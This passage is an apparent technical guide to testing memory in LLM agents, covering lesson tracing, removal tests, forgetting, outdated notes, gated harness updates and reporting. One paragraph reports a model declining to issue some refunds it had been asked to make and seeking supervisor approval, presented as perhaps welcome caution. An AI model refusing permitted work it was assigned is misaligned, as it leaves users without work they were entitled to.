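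Training can tie the model and harness together even more closely. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness retained its private reasoning, as OpenAI does in training. Some of the gain may come from having more information, and some from working under familiar conditions. Swapping harnesses after training can't separate these two effects. Someone would have to train a second copy of the model without retained reasoning and run both copies in both harnesses. For a commercial model, only the developer can do that.

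## Tracing a memory from writing to use

Suppose the database agent averages 0.60 both with its notes file and after resets. The gain is zero, but the developer can't tell from this what to fix. The model may never have inferred that Electronics prices are in cents, or it may have written this down wrongly. The harness may have lost the note or left it out of the context. The model may have received the note and not used it. The notes may have helped on ten questions and hurt on ten others, or there may have been nothing worth learning.

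*VibeMemBench* (2026) aims to rule out the last explanation. It has 111 coding tasks from 90 software projects, with records of 3,634 earlier attempts at other tasks in the same projects. It includes a task only if a lesson from these records had raised a reference model's success rate. Three other models then tried the tasks with four existing memory systems, which had to extract and find such lessons themselves. Eleven of the twelve combinations did no better than the same model without memory.

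When the testers put the verified lessons directly into the context, success rose by 0, 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points for the same three models. All three intervals include zero, so even perfect delivery might not have helped much. Still, most of the memory systems lowered the scores. *VibeMemBench* attributes this mainly to the form of what the systems supplied, which included too much raw transcript.

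### Five checks

A lesson must pass five checks before it can change what an agent does. Each needs its own record and its own intervention.

| Check | Record the tester needs | Intervention that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model notice the lesson? | The full transcript of the session | State the lesson during the session, then let the agent write its own notes |
| Did it write the lesson correctly? | The notes as they stood right after the session | Put a correct note in the store and let the rest of the system run as usual |
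| Did the store keep the note? | A dated copy of the store after every task | Restore the lost or altered note |
| Did the harness deliver it? | The exact text of every request to the model | Put the stored note into the context by hand |
| Did the model act on it? | The context before delivery and all later actions | Remove or alter the delivered note and rerun the task several times |

Working backwards from use is easiest. If the agent succeeds when the tester puts the correct note into its context, the model can use the note and the fault is in an earlier step. If the agent also succeeds when the correct note is only in the store, delivery from the store to the context works too.

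In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of repair on a small model that answers questions about past conversations that include images. They replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the answer became correct. This located the source of 394 of 467 failures. Retrieval caused 34% of the 394, writing 18% and later updates to the store 10%. In the remaining 38%, the model had the right evidence and still answered wrongly. These shares could be quite different for an agent that repairs software or queries databases.

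### One wrong answer

On Wednesday a user asks how many Electronics products cost less than $20. The agent filters for prices below 20 instead of 2,000 and gives a wrong answer. The tester traces Monday's lesson about cents.

1. **Noticed.** Monday's transcript shows that the model worked out the unit after its first query returned too many products.
2. **Written.** The copy of the notes from Monday evening contains the sentence "Electronics prices (prc) are in cents."
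3. **Kept.** The file has grown to 60 entries by Wednesday, but the sentence is still there.
4. **Delivered.** The harness now searches for the six entries closest to the question instead of loading the whole file. The log of Wednesday's request contains six entries about products and reviews, and none about prices. This check fails.
5. **Acted on.** Wednesday's run can't settle this, because the model never received the note. The tester adds it to the context by hand and runs the question ten times. The model filters for 2,000 in six runs and for 20 in the other four.

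Delivery caused this failure, but a better search would fix only part of the problem.

The same checks on many lessons give a rate for each stage. Suppose the agent writes 80% of lessons correctly, the harness delivers 50% of those when they are needed, and the model acts on 60% of the delivered ones. To keep the example short, the first rate includes noticing, and the store loses nothing. The share of lessons that affect behaviour is

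$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24,$$

or 24%. Perfect delivery would double this to 48%. Perfect use would raise it to 40%, and perfect writing only to 30%.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on just the lessons that passed the earlier checks, so a tester can't combine a delivery rate from one benchmark with a usage rate from another. Fixing one step can also change the later rates. Loading all 60 entries would deliver every note, but the model might then overlook more of them.

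### Lessons that start out wrong

A wrong note can pass every later check of whether it was kept and used. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose. The agent saw a bar on the screen, guessed that it showed a limit on moves, and filed this guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS". From then on it treated the guess as fact. The note stayed in memory and the model relied on it, so only comparing it with the original observations could have revealed the problem.

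Agents often have to guess at lessons because they learn only whether an attempt succeeded, not which of its actions mattered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In others, the agent applied a valid item in the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one.

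WikiTrace links each lesson to the record of the attempt it came from and instructs the agent to check that record when a lesson seems doubtful. An agent using it averaged 90.2 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for an agent with the same lessons but no records and 79.5 for one without memory. The agent with only the lessons also lacked the instruction to check, so part of the 3.2-point difference may come from the instruction.

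### Prose notes and runnable notes

The later agents that Wu and colleagues studied also kept prose notes, but stored much of their knowledge as Python scripts. The harness logged every action and the board that followed it.

Suppose such an agent believes that a certain key moves a block up by two cells. It can write this belief as a function that takes a board and a key and returns the predicted next board. It can then run the function on every logged move and compare the predictions with what happened. If they differ at any move, the rule is wrong or incomplete. The agent could also write the belief as a sentence in a notes file, but a computer can't run that sentence. The model would have to check it by rereading the log, and may repeat the misreading that produced it.

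The study covers seven runs with three models on the public games. Of the 4,907 scripts the agents wrote, 1,979 opened the log. The prose notes only grew. In the game wa30, the agent first recorded a two-cell model of the player, then "corrected" it to a one-cell model, and 80 actions later returned to the two-cell model. It left both versions in the file and marked neither as withdrawn.

The scripts rarely served as a lasting library of skills. Of the 630 calls from one script to another, only 33 crossed from one level to the next, and the agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a level change. They usually carried a rule forward by rewriting it without the details of the old level.

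A script that agrees with the log has been tested only on the cases in the log. If the early agent never reached its supposed move limit, no replay could have shown whether the limit was real. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare the same agent with prose alone and with code, so they explain why runnable notes are easier to check but don't measure how much they help. The database agent could also make its note about cents checkable by saving it with a query that prints the median price in each product group and running that query whenever it doubts the unit.

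### Kept but not delivered

When a system merges or rewrites stored notes, it can repair them, as Anthropic's dreaming did in the Pokémon game, but it can also lose facts. Jiang and colleagues found a merged record that still contained a fact but had become so long that the search no longer found it. Splitting the record again restored the answer. A tester who only checked whether the fact was in the store would have missed this failure.

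Delivery can also fail when the notes are good. In the experiments by Lenton and colleagues, GLM's harness showed it the relevant entry on only 40 of 154 returns to a puzzle. Partial delivery is harder to spot, because the retrieved text is on the right topic but lacks a necessary detail. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a woman called Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returned a memory that mentioned "certain visits to places" but not the hometown, so the model answered "maybe" when asked whether she would write from a coastal resort.

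Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express the role of delivery in a formula. For a given question, the effect of having memory $m$ in the store is

$$U(m) = P(m \in R) \times U_R(m),$$

where $P(m \in R)$ is the probability that the search retrieves the memory and $U_R(m)$ is its effect once retrieved. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that the memory is useless or that it never reached the model.

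If a tester deletes a note from the store in a removal test and nothing changes, the note may never have been in the context. In Behnam and Wang's experiments, 52.2% of random changes to the store left the retrieved text unchanged. They instead reserve a few places in the context for memories chosen at random, so that every memory under test is sometimes present and sometimes absent. With a small notes file, a tester could flip a coin for each note before each run to decide whether to include it in the context.

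### Delivered but not acted on

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) followed what happened to memories after delivery in 8,000 attempts at software repairs. An agent running GPT-6 Luna worked through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in a fixed order, four times with each of four memory configurations and four times without memory. The configurations came from three systems: MemGovern, which supplies a fixed library of cards about past repairs, and Mem0 and TencentDB Agent Memory, which build up their records as the agent works.

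The agent solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of tasks with memory and 73.0% without it. These differences are smaller than the variation among the runs without memory, which ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%.

A language model then judged what the agent did with each delivered entry. It was given the exact text delivered, everything else in the context at that moment, and the rest of the attempt. Assigning credit requires the earlier context because the agent may already have had the idea. Suppose a note says that a program should wait between retries, and the agent then adds a delay. If the agent had already planned to add one, the note gets no credit. If the agent had only wondered whether a delay was necessary, the judge doesn't decide either way. If the agent had not raised the idea at all, the judge credits the note.

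The judge assessed 172,194 entries and found 6,507 of them relevant. Depending on the configuration, 51% to 80% of the relevant entries went unused. The agent visibly acted on 714 entries. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference and 213 had an unclear effect.

Visible harm was therefore far too rare to cancel the visible benefits, but the benefits were also rare. Of the 383 attempts with helpful memory, 260 were on tasks where the agent hardly needed it, having solved them in all four runs without memory, and 89 of the 383 failed anyway. Memory also raised the average cost per task by 9% to 293%.

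Nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones. Some of MemGovern's cards also came from earlier attempts to fix the same bugs the benchmark uses, and these account for at least 7 of its 84 helpful entries. MemGovern may be less useful on new bugs.

Asking an agent what it remembers won't reveal this kind of failure. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 1,000 user preferences in two ways. One was a direct question about a fact, such as an allergy, and the other was a request that the fact should affect, such as asking for a restaurant dish. The best of 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall.

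In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured memory use by tracing particular values into the agent's actions. In one of their customer-support tasks, the agent and a customer agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent has to issue the refund without being given the amount again. An automatic *leak check* confirms that the amount appears nowhere in the later session's inputs or the starting database. In the pilot study, agents without memory solved none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session.

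Early trials had another flaw, which was that some agents issued the refund in the first session, so it was already done when the later check ran. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the agent makes the required change during the later session.

Their *utilization rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent put all the correct values into its tool calls, counting only tasks in which every correct value reached the context. The *ignore rate* is the remainder. In the pilot, which used GPT-4.1 mini, a search returned the correct value in 55 of the hardest tasks and the agent acted on it in 30, an ignore rate of 45%. The name "ignore" is slightly misleading here because facts had changed between sessions in these tasks, so the agent may have used its memory but picked the old value.

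The full experiment covered 13,500 episodes with three models, three fields of work and three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, success with search-based memory ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the model and field. With a summary that a model rewrote after each session, it ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. One of the results for search-based memory varied from 0.45 to 0.90 between repeated runs of the same model, so a single run would not have been a reliable measure of that system.

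Mishra and Mishra also divided the extra successes by the extra cost:

$$\frac{\text{success with memory} - \text{success without}}{\text{cost with memory} - \text{cost without}}.$$

On the easiest customer-support tasks, a store of structured facts produced 4,839 extra successes per extra dollar. Replaying the full history produced 1,222 to 1,741, depending on the field. The best method in each field was 2.7 to 3.9 times as economical as replaying the history. These figures come from the pilot, which used one inexpensive model at mid-2026 prices.

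An agent may also have a good reason not to act on a memory. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the remembered refund amounts but declined to issue some of the refunds. It objected that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages" and asked for a supervisor's approval. Its success rate was 0.75 even with the full history in its context, while the three models in the main experiment reached 1.00. Its memory had worked, and a company might well prefer this caution.

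### Use that leaves no trace

A model may use a memory without the transcript showing it. For example, a note about where a project keeps its tests can save an agent from searching the wrong folder, but the transcript won't show that the agent would otherwise have searched there. So when Xu, Li and Xu report no influence, they mean that the record doesn't establish any use, not that the memory had no effect.

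A removal test can detect such hidden use. The tester takes the note out of the context, leaves everything else the same and reruns the task from that point. If the agent's behaviour changes more than it does between identical reruns, the note affected it, whether or not the agent mentioned the note.

One rerun of each kind is not enough. Lee and colleagues found that their agent failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it usually solved, even without memory. Large effects need fewer runs to detect, but an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one requires nearly 400 runs of each kind.

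Removing a note also shortens the context and changes its layout, which can affect the result. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank, a system that supplies condensed lessons, on four groups of web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made little difference. The agent had benefited from having some text there, but apparently not from what the lessons said. In other systems, replacing detailed records of past attempts with irrelevant ones usually lowered success a lot. A removal test should therefore include a third condition, with irrelevant text of the same length and format.

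If the same fact appears elsewhere in the context, removing a note may not reveal that the agent used it. The tester can remove every copy of the fact, or change it in the note and see whether the agent's actions change to match. If the tester changes the unit in the note about Electronics prices to "tenths of a cent" and the agent then filters for 20,000 instead of 2,000, it must be relying on the note. The tester should do this on a copy of the system so that the false note doesn't affect later tasks.

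Hidden use of a memory can explain a higher score only if it affects the score. In the study by Xu, Li and Xu, the 95% intervals for the difference in success rate between the agents with and without memory extend to at most 1.5 percentage points in memory's favour. Hidden use is therefore unlikely to have added much to the overall success rate, although hidden benefits and harms on individual tasks could still cancel out.

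## Checking for forgetting and outdated notes

In June the database agent learns that Electronics prices are in cents. It spends July and August on questions about review dates, and its score rises all summer. In September a user asks about expensive Electronics products again, and the agent filters for the wrong number. The model's weights haven't changed since June, but the agent can no longer do something it used to do. Its score on recent questions didn't show this because none of those questions involved prices.

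### Forgetting with and without weight changes

Researchers first studied this problem in neural networks. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot almost all of the first. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because a network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training on one task can alter weights that another task depends on. One common remedy, rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training. Another limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Language models also forget when developers train them on one task after another. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites a study in which a language model forgot a great deal, but less when rehearsal used examples the model had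 generated itself.

Freezing the weights prevents this kind of forgetting, but changes to an agent's stored state or harness can still have the same effect as forgetting. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) calls the resulting loss of reliability "agent aging".

New notes can crowd out old ones when the store has limited space or the harness loads only a few entries. *Library Drift* found that retrieval gets worse when an agent keeps adding skills without removing unhelpful ones.

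An agent can lose details when it rewrites its memory. In *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4 repeatedly condensed the correct solutions to a set of ARC-AGI puzzles into lessons. It then failed on about half of those puzzles, although it had solved all of them without memory. Agents can also lose information quickly within a single task. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that rewrite their memory at every step. A message about an invalid action was still in memory after two steps in only 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%.

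Routing rules, which determine what notes, skills and tools the harness gives the model, can also change. Suppose a new rule sends every question containing the word "reviews" to a skill for handling dates. The harness may then no longer give the model the note about cents for a question about expensive products with many reviews.

Finally, a note can become false because the world has changed. Checking that the note is still in the store will not reveal this.

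### Measuring what later learning does to earlier tasks

*Plasticity* is a system's ability to learn new things, and *stability* is its ability to keep what it has already learned. An agent that never updates its notes is perfectly stable but learns nothing, so a tester has to measure both.

The usual measure of what later learning does to earlier tasks is *backward transfer*. Let $a_{j,k}$ be the score on task $k$ after the agent has finished learning task $j$. With $K$ tasks,

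$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(a_{K,k} - a_{k,k}\right).$$

The sum omits the last task because no task comes after it. Suppose an agent learns tasks A, B and C in that order. Its score on A falls from 80 just after learning it to 68 at the end, while its score on B rises from 70 to 72. Backward transfer is (−12 + 2)/2 = −5. If the agent scores 90 on C, its final average is 76.7, which doesn't show that it lost 12 points on A.

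Many studies also report *forgetting*, which counts only losses. In the example, forgetting is (12 + 0)/2 = 6. Noise in the scores inflates this measure. If every score has an independent standard error of 3 points, an agent that hasn't changed will show about 1.7 points of forgetting on average, because the measure counts chance drops but not chance rises. Backward transfer counts both, so it would average zero for the same agent.

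### Twenty rules and a steam pipe

In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SeqMem-Eval, a method for retesting earlier tasks as an agent's memory changes. They tested eight memory methods with two models, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7, on six datasets that include programming, engineering questions and household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent works through each dataset once, updating its memory along the way. At intervals, they retest the agent on earlier tasks with its updated memory and test it on held-out questions that never enter the memory.

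With Qwen, an update often raised accuracy on the task that prompted it by less than 5 points, and sometimes lowered that accuracy. The benefit to earlier tasks didn't grow reliably with further updates, and measured forgetting generally increased.

Some of that increase may come from the formula, which compares the latest result with the best earlier one. Suppose an agent always has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. With one earlier check, there is a 21% chance that it was right then and is wrong now, which counts as forgetting. With four earlier checks, the figure is 30%, because the agent has had more opportunities to be right at least once. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but measured forgetting can rise over time even if the memory does no harm.

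The clearest evidence comes from one engineering question about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe. Dong and colleagues asked the agent this held-out question at nine points in a sequence of 873 others. The agent used ExpeL-MT, a method that allows three attempts per question and keeps a list of at most 20 general rules.

| Questions completed | Rules about heat and steam | Answer |
|---|---|---|
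| 97 | 5 | Right |
| 194 | 6 | Wrong |
| 291 | 4 | Right |
| 388 | 3 | Right |
| 485 | 1 | Right |
| 582 | 0 | Wrong |
| 679 | 0 | Wrong |
| 776 | 0 | Wrong |
| 873 | 0 | Wrong |

The sequence had moved on to electrical engineering, and rules about circuits and signals had replaced the ones about heat. The similar solved questions that the agent retrieved remained relevant throughout, so a failed search doesn't explain the errors. The agent probably made them because it had lost the heat rules, although it also got the question wrong once when it had six of those rules. Putting the old rules back into the final memory and asking the question several times would test this directly.

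The overall score did not show this decline. ExpeL-MT was the best method on the engineering dataset, answering 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.3% without memory. Much of the gain came from the extra attempts, since a version with one attempt scored 53.6%. On the 96 held-out questions, ExpeL-MT improved early and then fell back to 54.2%, close to the 50.0% it would have scored without memory.

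A falling score within the sequence is weaker evidence of forgetting. On ALFWorld, the running average of another method, Agent Workflow Memory, fell from a peak of 100% to 51.4%. But the agent without memory scored 52.9% overall, so the later tasks may have been harder.

### Tasks that help or contradict one another

The datasets in SeqMem-Eval weren't designed so that one question would help with another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds controlled streams in which an earlier task produces part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow that a later task can reuse. In coding, research and language reasoning, the paper compares these with naive streams, which don't guarantee that anything will be reusable.

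The memory designs differed little on the naive streams but showed clearer differences in plasticity on the controlled streams. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. A single final average over these tasks would mix cases where memory could help with cases where it could only distract the agent. Known connections between tasks also make failures easier to trace. If question 30 needs a unit the agent discovered on question 3, the tester knows which note to look for when the agent gets question 30 wrong.

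Related tasks can also conflict. Chen and colleagues built a stream of conflicting tasks from two groups of requests that an agent handles by calling functions. In the first 50 tasks, the user leaves out a necessary detail and the agent has to ask for it. In the next 50, the user supplies everything and unnecessary questions count against the agent. Both groups use the same functions and almost identical wording, and nobody tells the agent that the rule has changed.

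The table shows how the three methods did on separate test questions, in percentage points above or below the agent's starting score.

| | GEPA | ReasoningBank | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details, just after practice | +15.5 | +12.5 | +9.5 |
| Missing details, at the end | +2.5 | +4.5 | +11.5 |
| Complete requests, at the end | +6.5 | +4.5 | −2.0 |
| Final average | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
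| Backward transfer | −13.0 | −8.0 | +2.0 |

GEPA and Meta-Harness have nearly equal final averages, but GEPA lost most of what it had first learned. Meta-Harness kept its early learning and failed to learn the second group.

GEPA rewrites a shared section of the prompt. The agent asked for the missing detail in 29.8% of attempts after the first block, but in only 11.2% after the second, when the revised prompt told it to act directly.

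ReasoningBank keeps its old lessons and retrieves the one that best matches the request. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the other group for 52% of the requests with missing details. A stricter similarity threshold would not have helped, because requests were as similar across the two groups as within them.

Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code, but keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current tasks. This check rejected at least half of its edits. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, the method's stability score on this stream fell from −0.5 to −5.5. This score counts both forgetting and harm to tasks the agent hasn't practised yet.

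When other work arrived in a longer stream, GEPA replaced seven prompt sections about databases, 3,386 characters in all, with one section of 1,034 characters. A 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end. Mixing the task groups, which resembles rehearsal for a neural network, reduced GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9 because the groups kept competing for space in one prompt.

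*Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* recommends dividing memory into modules, so that an update affects only the requests that retrieve the changed module. This could have protected the database instructions. It would help less with the requests that have missing details, because the harness would first have to identify which group a request belongs to.

### Testing an update before keeping it

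*Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *harness-level forgetting* for the loss of earlier behaviour after a change to the harness or its stored state. Its remedy is to test every update before it takes effect.

1. The model proposes a revised harness, which may include new memories, skills, prompts or routing rules.
2. An evaluation program runs the old and new versions on validation examples of the current task.
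3. It also runs both on *anchors*, saved examples of earlier tasks that the update procedure can't see.
4. It accepts the revision only if the current score improves by a set amount, the outputs are valid, and the revision breaks no more than $b$ anchors that the old version solved.

With $b = 0$, the program rejects any revision that breaks even one such anchor, and with $b = \infty$, it ignores the anchors. Kang and colleagues compared these two settings on six kinds of ALFWorld tasks, which Qwen3.5-9B learned one after another.

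| | No broken anchors allowed | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | 61.74% | 62.98% |
| Average forgetting | 2.64% | 10.94% |
| Average on the first five kinds of task | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Final score on tasks with two objects | 76.5% | 100% |

The version without a limit has the higher final average, but its lead comes entirely from the tasks with two objects, and the test contains only 17 of those. The published percentages imply that each version solved 81 of the 134 test tasks. The averages differ because every kind of task counts equally, however many examples it has.

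A strict limit can also block useful updates. Results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a sequence of four text datasets varied with the limit as follows.

| Broken anchors allowed | Final average | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39% |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22% |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00% |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45% |

Allowing one broken anchor gave the best final average, but almost all of its advantage over allowing none came from a single dataset of school mathematics problems. With a newer DeepSeek model on the same four datasets, the version without a limit forgot hardly any more and had the best average, at 76.10% against 70.65% for a limit of zero. These results support checking old tasks before an update, but not any particular limit.

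One reason not to set the limit at zero failures is that anchors can fail by chance. Suppose the agent currently solves 240 anchors, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any run for reasons unrelated to the update. A harmless update would pass only 9% of the time. The tester could instead rerun each failed anchor several times and reject the update only if the failure persists.

Anchors also can't prevent forgetting on examples they don't cover. Some forgetting occurred on the separate test examples even with a limit of zero. If a fact has changed, an anchor with the old answer would lead the program to reject a correct update.

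### Notes that were true when written

Outdated notes can make an agent do worse than it would with no notes. Sun and Zhang (*When Memory Lies*, 2026) tested this in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. They gave agents a remembered map and then changed the grid. Four language models played a total of 12,000 games through text.

In the main condition with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, agents that trusted the outdated map reached the goal in 14.4% of games and died in 74.4%. Agents without a map reached the goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Fatal games with the outdated map lasted about eight steps, while successful games lasted more than 14. *When Memory Lies* attributes the early deaths to agents following the map straight to a cell that had become a hole. An agent without a map has less reason to take such a direct route.

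The repair that worked was checking each remembered entry just before the agent used it and removing any that were no longer true. A perfect check raised the success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, and a trained check that had to judge the entries itself came close. Checked memory was safer than unchecked memory with all four models, but with the Claude and Qwen models, using no memory was competitive or safer.

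Checking notes at the time of use matters most when the agent receives no notice of a change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that a memory system can't correct a note in response to new information if none arrives. The old notes may also all agree with one another, so a search for contradictions will find nothing, and the agent has to check the current state of the world instead.

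The agent has to weigh the effort of checking a note against the risk of a wrong answer. In the database task, a correct answer earns 14/15 of a point after one query and 13/15 after two. Suppose the agent has a note of the price unit and can use its second query to confirm it, and that using the wrong unit always leads to a wrong answer. If the note is outdated with probability $p$, the agent earns $\frac{14}{15}(1-p)$ on average by trusting it and 13/15 by checking it, so checking is worthwhile when $p$ is above 1/14, or about 7%. For a decision that is hard to reverse, checking would be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

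Even when the agent discovers a change, correcting one note may not be enough. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) examined conclusions that agents had drawn from a fact before it was corrected. Correcting the fact but leaving an outdated conclusion in memory gave 90.7% accuracy on 462 later questions. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the extra text was not the problem. For the database agent, correcting the note about cents would not fix a saved program that still multiplies dollars by 100.

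Deleting too much is also a risk. *StaleBench* (2026) tested ERASE, a method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts closest to a new statement. Only 1.3% of the answers were outdated, but 13.3% of the facts could no longer be retrieved in any version. The model had deleted facts about people or things that the new statement wasn't about.

Keeping every version avoids this loss, but the old values can then mislead the model. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a store that presented old and new values as separate dated records led to 72 correct answers out of 81, while describing the same kind of history in ordinary prose led to 79. The paper attributes the difference to old values appearing alongside current ones. *STALE* (2026), which tests models on 400 scenarios where facts about a user change, found that models could identify an outdated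 memory and still fail to act on the new information, much as agents ignore other memories they are given.

### A test schedule

A test for forgetting has to return to old tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses 12 rounds of program repairs, in which some kinds of fault return after several others. It scores the agent on the same bank of tasks before the first update and after each decision to accept or reject an update. A test for outdated notes has to change something the agent relies on. *EvoArena* (2026) builds successive versions of a computer task in which files move or commands change while the goal stays the same. The database migration that Asawa and colleagues use is another such change.

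The database agent could follow a schedule that combines both. It works on 20 questions about Electronics prices, then 20 about review dates and 20 about verified purchases. The tester keeps 30 more questions of each kind as probes.

| When | What the tester does | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | Ask all 90 probes | This is the starting score for each kind |
| After each block of 20 | Ask all 90 probes again | The kind just practised shows plasticity, earlier kinds show backward transfer, and later kinds show any harm before practice |
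| After the third block | Copy the agent and database, and convert Electronics prices from cents to dollars in one copy without telling the agent | The two copies differ only in this fact |
| Immediately, then after 5, 10 and 20 more mixed questions | Ask the probes in both copies | Price probes show outdated notes and recovery, and the other probes show damage to facts that haven't changed |

The tester should run the probes on a temporary copy of the agent and then delete the copy. Otherwise the probes would give the agent extra practice and could prevent the forgetting they are meant to detect. Every temporary copy should start from the same saved state, including the notes and the harness's prompts and routing rules.

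The price change should come only after the probes following the third block have shown that the agent relies on the note about cents. If the agent had never saved the note, or had already lost it, there would be no note to become outdated.

The copy with unchanged prices is necessary because the agent may forget things during the last 20 questions for reasons unrelated to the price change. Suppose accuracy on price questions falls from 85% to 40% in the changed copy and from 85% to 83% in the unchanged one. The price change then accounts for 43 points of the 45-point drop.

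The tester also needs a reset control in the changed database. If the control scores 65%, the outdated notes are lowering the agent's accuracy by 25 points, and they do more harm than good until its accuracy rises above 65% again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends recording how long the agent takes to detect a change, how many steps it needs to recover, how long errors from outdated information last, and any damage to its knowledge of unchanged facts.

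The tester can then repeat the last part of the schedule and tell the agent about the new price unit. If the agent recovers immediately, its main problem was failing to detect the change. If it still filters for cents, the tester should check whether the agent corrected the note, whether an old program or conclusion remains, and whether the corrected note reached the model.

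## Stating the result and deciding when to test again

Suppose the company that runs the database agent has finished its tests and wants to announce that "our agent learns from experience". The claim may be true, but nobody outside the company could check it, because it doesn't specify which agent was tested, what experience the agent had, which tasks it improved on or what it was compared with.

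Here is a claim that goes no further than what was tested in the earlier invented comparison of three versions: "On 40 new questions about one product database, version 2.3 of our agent earned an average reward of 0.80 when it kept its notes between questions and 0.60 when we wiped them before each one. A simpler agent without notes earned 0.70." It applies only to fresh instances. To repeat the test, a reader also needs a record like this one.

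| What to report | Entry for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Model | June 1 version, medium reasoning effort, weights fixed |
| Harness | Version 2.3, with all prompts attached |
| Tools | One SQL tool, limited to 15 queries per question, and one notes tool |
| Starting stored state | An empty notes file |
| Experience | The 40 questions themselves, all about one database |
| Feedback | After each question, the agent finds out whether its answer was right |
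| Budget | The spending limit per question, and the actual cost with and without notes |
| Controls | The same agent with its notes wiped, and a simple agent without notes |
| Runs | Five of each version, in five random orders |
| Uncertainty | A gain of 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.27 that allows for variation in both the agent and its control |
| Test machine | Processor, memory and time limits, the same for every run |

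The last row is easy to forget. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, between the machine set-ups with the most and least resources. If the agent with notes ran on the better machine, a difference of that size could look like learning.

It also helps to write the claim before the runs, leaving blanks for the numbers. The company's press office might still broaden it in one of these ways.

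| Press release | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Our AI model teaches itself your database" | The model's weights were the same at the end as at the start. The improvement belongs to the agent with its notes. |
| "Learning makes it a third better" | 0.80 is a third more than 0.60, but only 14% more than the 0.70 that a customer could get from the simple agent. |
| "The longer you use it, the better it handles any data" | The test covered 40 questions about one database. It included no other database and no longer period of use. |

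### What official guidance asks for

*Best Practice* (2026) covers part of this record. It is government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators to keep full logs, run several trials, report uncertainty, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

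However, the document covers testing models, not agents. For tests of agents, it refers readers to other work, including AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agent systems as well as language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, and the international network was still citing the draft in July. NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion publication on statistics and warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can hide assumptions or misstate the uncertainty.

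The network's list of things to record doesn't include the contents of an agent's memory. A tester who followed the list exactly could run an agent with a year of notes in its memory and report only the model version and settings.

### When the test changes the agent

A test may change an agent that has stored state, while a model with fixed weights stays the same. This undermines several habits that testers have carried over from testing models.

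One test item can affect the agent's performance on the next. If question 12 leads the agent to save the meaning of the column vrf, question 13 becomes easier. This effect is what a test of learning measures, but it is an error in a test of SQL skill or safety. The tester can prevent it by restoring a saved copy, or *snapshot*, before every item, as in a reset control.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on this principle. Every task starts in a new container with a new conversation, and the environment deletes all files, processes and chat history afterwards. Only the agent's library of skills is kept, so any lasting change in behaviour must come through the library. The environment also saves a copy of the library at every update, which lets a tester find the update that caused a problem.

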